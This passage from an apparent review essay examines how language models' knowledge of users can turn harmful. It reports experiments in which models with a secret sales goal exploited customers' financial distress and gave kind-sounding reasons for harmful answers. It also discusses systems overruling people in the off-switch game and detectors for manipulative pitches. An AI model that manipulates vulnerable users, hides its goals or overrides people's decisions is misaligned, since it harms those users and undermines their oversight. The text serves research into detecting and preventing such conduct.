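Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, provide some support. They had 15 models advise the customers of invented companies, first without a sales goal and then with a secret instruction to promote whichever option the model had not recommended. One customer, who was extremely short of money, asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. Without the goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With the goal, it gave her lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

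To check whether models were exploiting such problems or just repeating what customers had told them, the researchers compared each message with one that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now":

targeting = rise in exploitation when the customer has the problem − rise when she does not

Across nine open models, this was 10.4 percentage points for money worries and 6.7 for distress. Twelve of the 15 models targeted at least one of these problems. GPT-6.1-sol promoted the secret goal in at most 2.1% of replies.

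The aim made a large difference, since the customer and the model were the same in both conditions. But the basic instruction named only the option to promote, and the models found the customer's weak point themselves. Their ability to read her situation let them pursue a bad aim in a more harmful way.

The neutral-ability reply also assumes that developers can choose a model's aim separately from its ability, which is doubtful when they train it for approval. This training rewards the model for using what it learns about people to win their approval, whether or not that helps them. The same reward can even favor different behavior if the model can tell users apart. Suppose that 98 of 100 users approve only of sound advice and the other two approve only of harmful encouragement.

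| What the model does | Users who approve |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 98 |
| Encourages everyone | 2 |
| Encourages only the two who want it | 100 |

A model does best by giving everyone sound advice if it can't tell these users apart, but by harming two of them if it can. The ability to distinguish users therefore leads to harm here, although its effect depends on the proportions. If 60 users wanted encouragement, a model that couldn't tell them apart would do best by encouraging everyone, and the ability to distinguish them would protect the other 40.

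A good aim isn't enough either. In the off-switch game, the robot's only goal is to do what is best for the person, yet it will wrongly overrule her if it is too confident or underestimates her judgment. A more accurate model of people makes a system with a good aim safer, but it can make the harm worse when the system aims at approval.

### Limiting, reading or redirecting the model of the user

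Kumar and Garrabrant argue for developing some capable systems without models of humans, but they did not test the idea. It seems most practical for tasks such as proving theorems, where a program can check the answer. It is hard to apply to chatbots, which learn from text that people wrote.

Developers could more easily limit the information a model has about the particular person judging it. Williams and colleagues note that models usually have no information about the paid raters who score their answers, so they can't exploit one rater's weaknesses. Models can still learn tricks that work on most raters. Hiding information about users in ordinary conversations would also make it harder for a chatbot to pitch its explanations at the right level.

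Another proposal is to make user models readable, so that people can see what a system has inferred about them. The dashboard and decoders described earlier partly do this, but their readings are sometimes wrong and don't always match how the model behaves. Those studies did not test whether reading a user model helps anyone catch manipulation. The model's written reasoning is not a reliable substitute, because models often adapt to users without mentioning it, and the models that Williams and colleagues trained gave kind reasons for harmful answers.

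There is more evidence for checking the answers themselves. Jiang and colleagues trained small classifiers to distinguish sales pitches that exploited a customer's situation from those that did not. The best was right 83% of the time when it could read both the customer's message and the reply. The classifiers did noticeably worse on kinds of vulnerability that were missing from their training. Unless their training included hidden goals, they could also seldom tell whether a company had ordered the pitch when it had told the model to hide its goal.

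A more direct remedy is to train models on how well their advice serves the person instead of on immediate approval. The shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues is the best evidence for this, because it changed when shoppers gave their ratings and measured the benefit separately. They also report that real participants in an online study got better results from the model trained this way and were more satisfied with it. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which is closer to people's interests than a thumbs up but still measures how they feel.

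Shopping advice is easy to score because a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. Advice about leaving a marriage is harder to score, and its results may take years to appear. People's preferences can also change in response to the system. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) supports learning what each person wants, but warns that a system might gradually shift those wants toward what suits a company or a political cause. The system could then appear to serve people's interests very well.

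Rewarding a system for tracking people's interests rather than their approval also gives it a reason to overrule them. If it learns that users often approve of things that harm them, it will expect them to make more mistakes, which in the off-switch game is a reason to stop asking them. Developers who do this would therefore also need to test whether the system still accepts a refusal when it is confident that the person is wrong.
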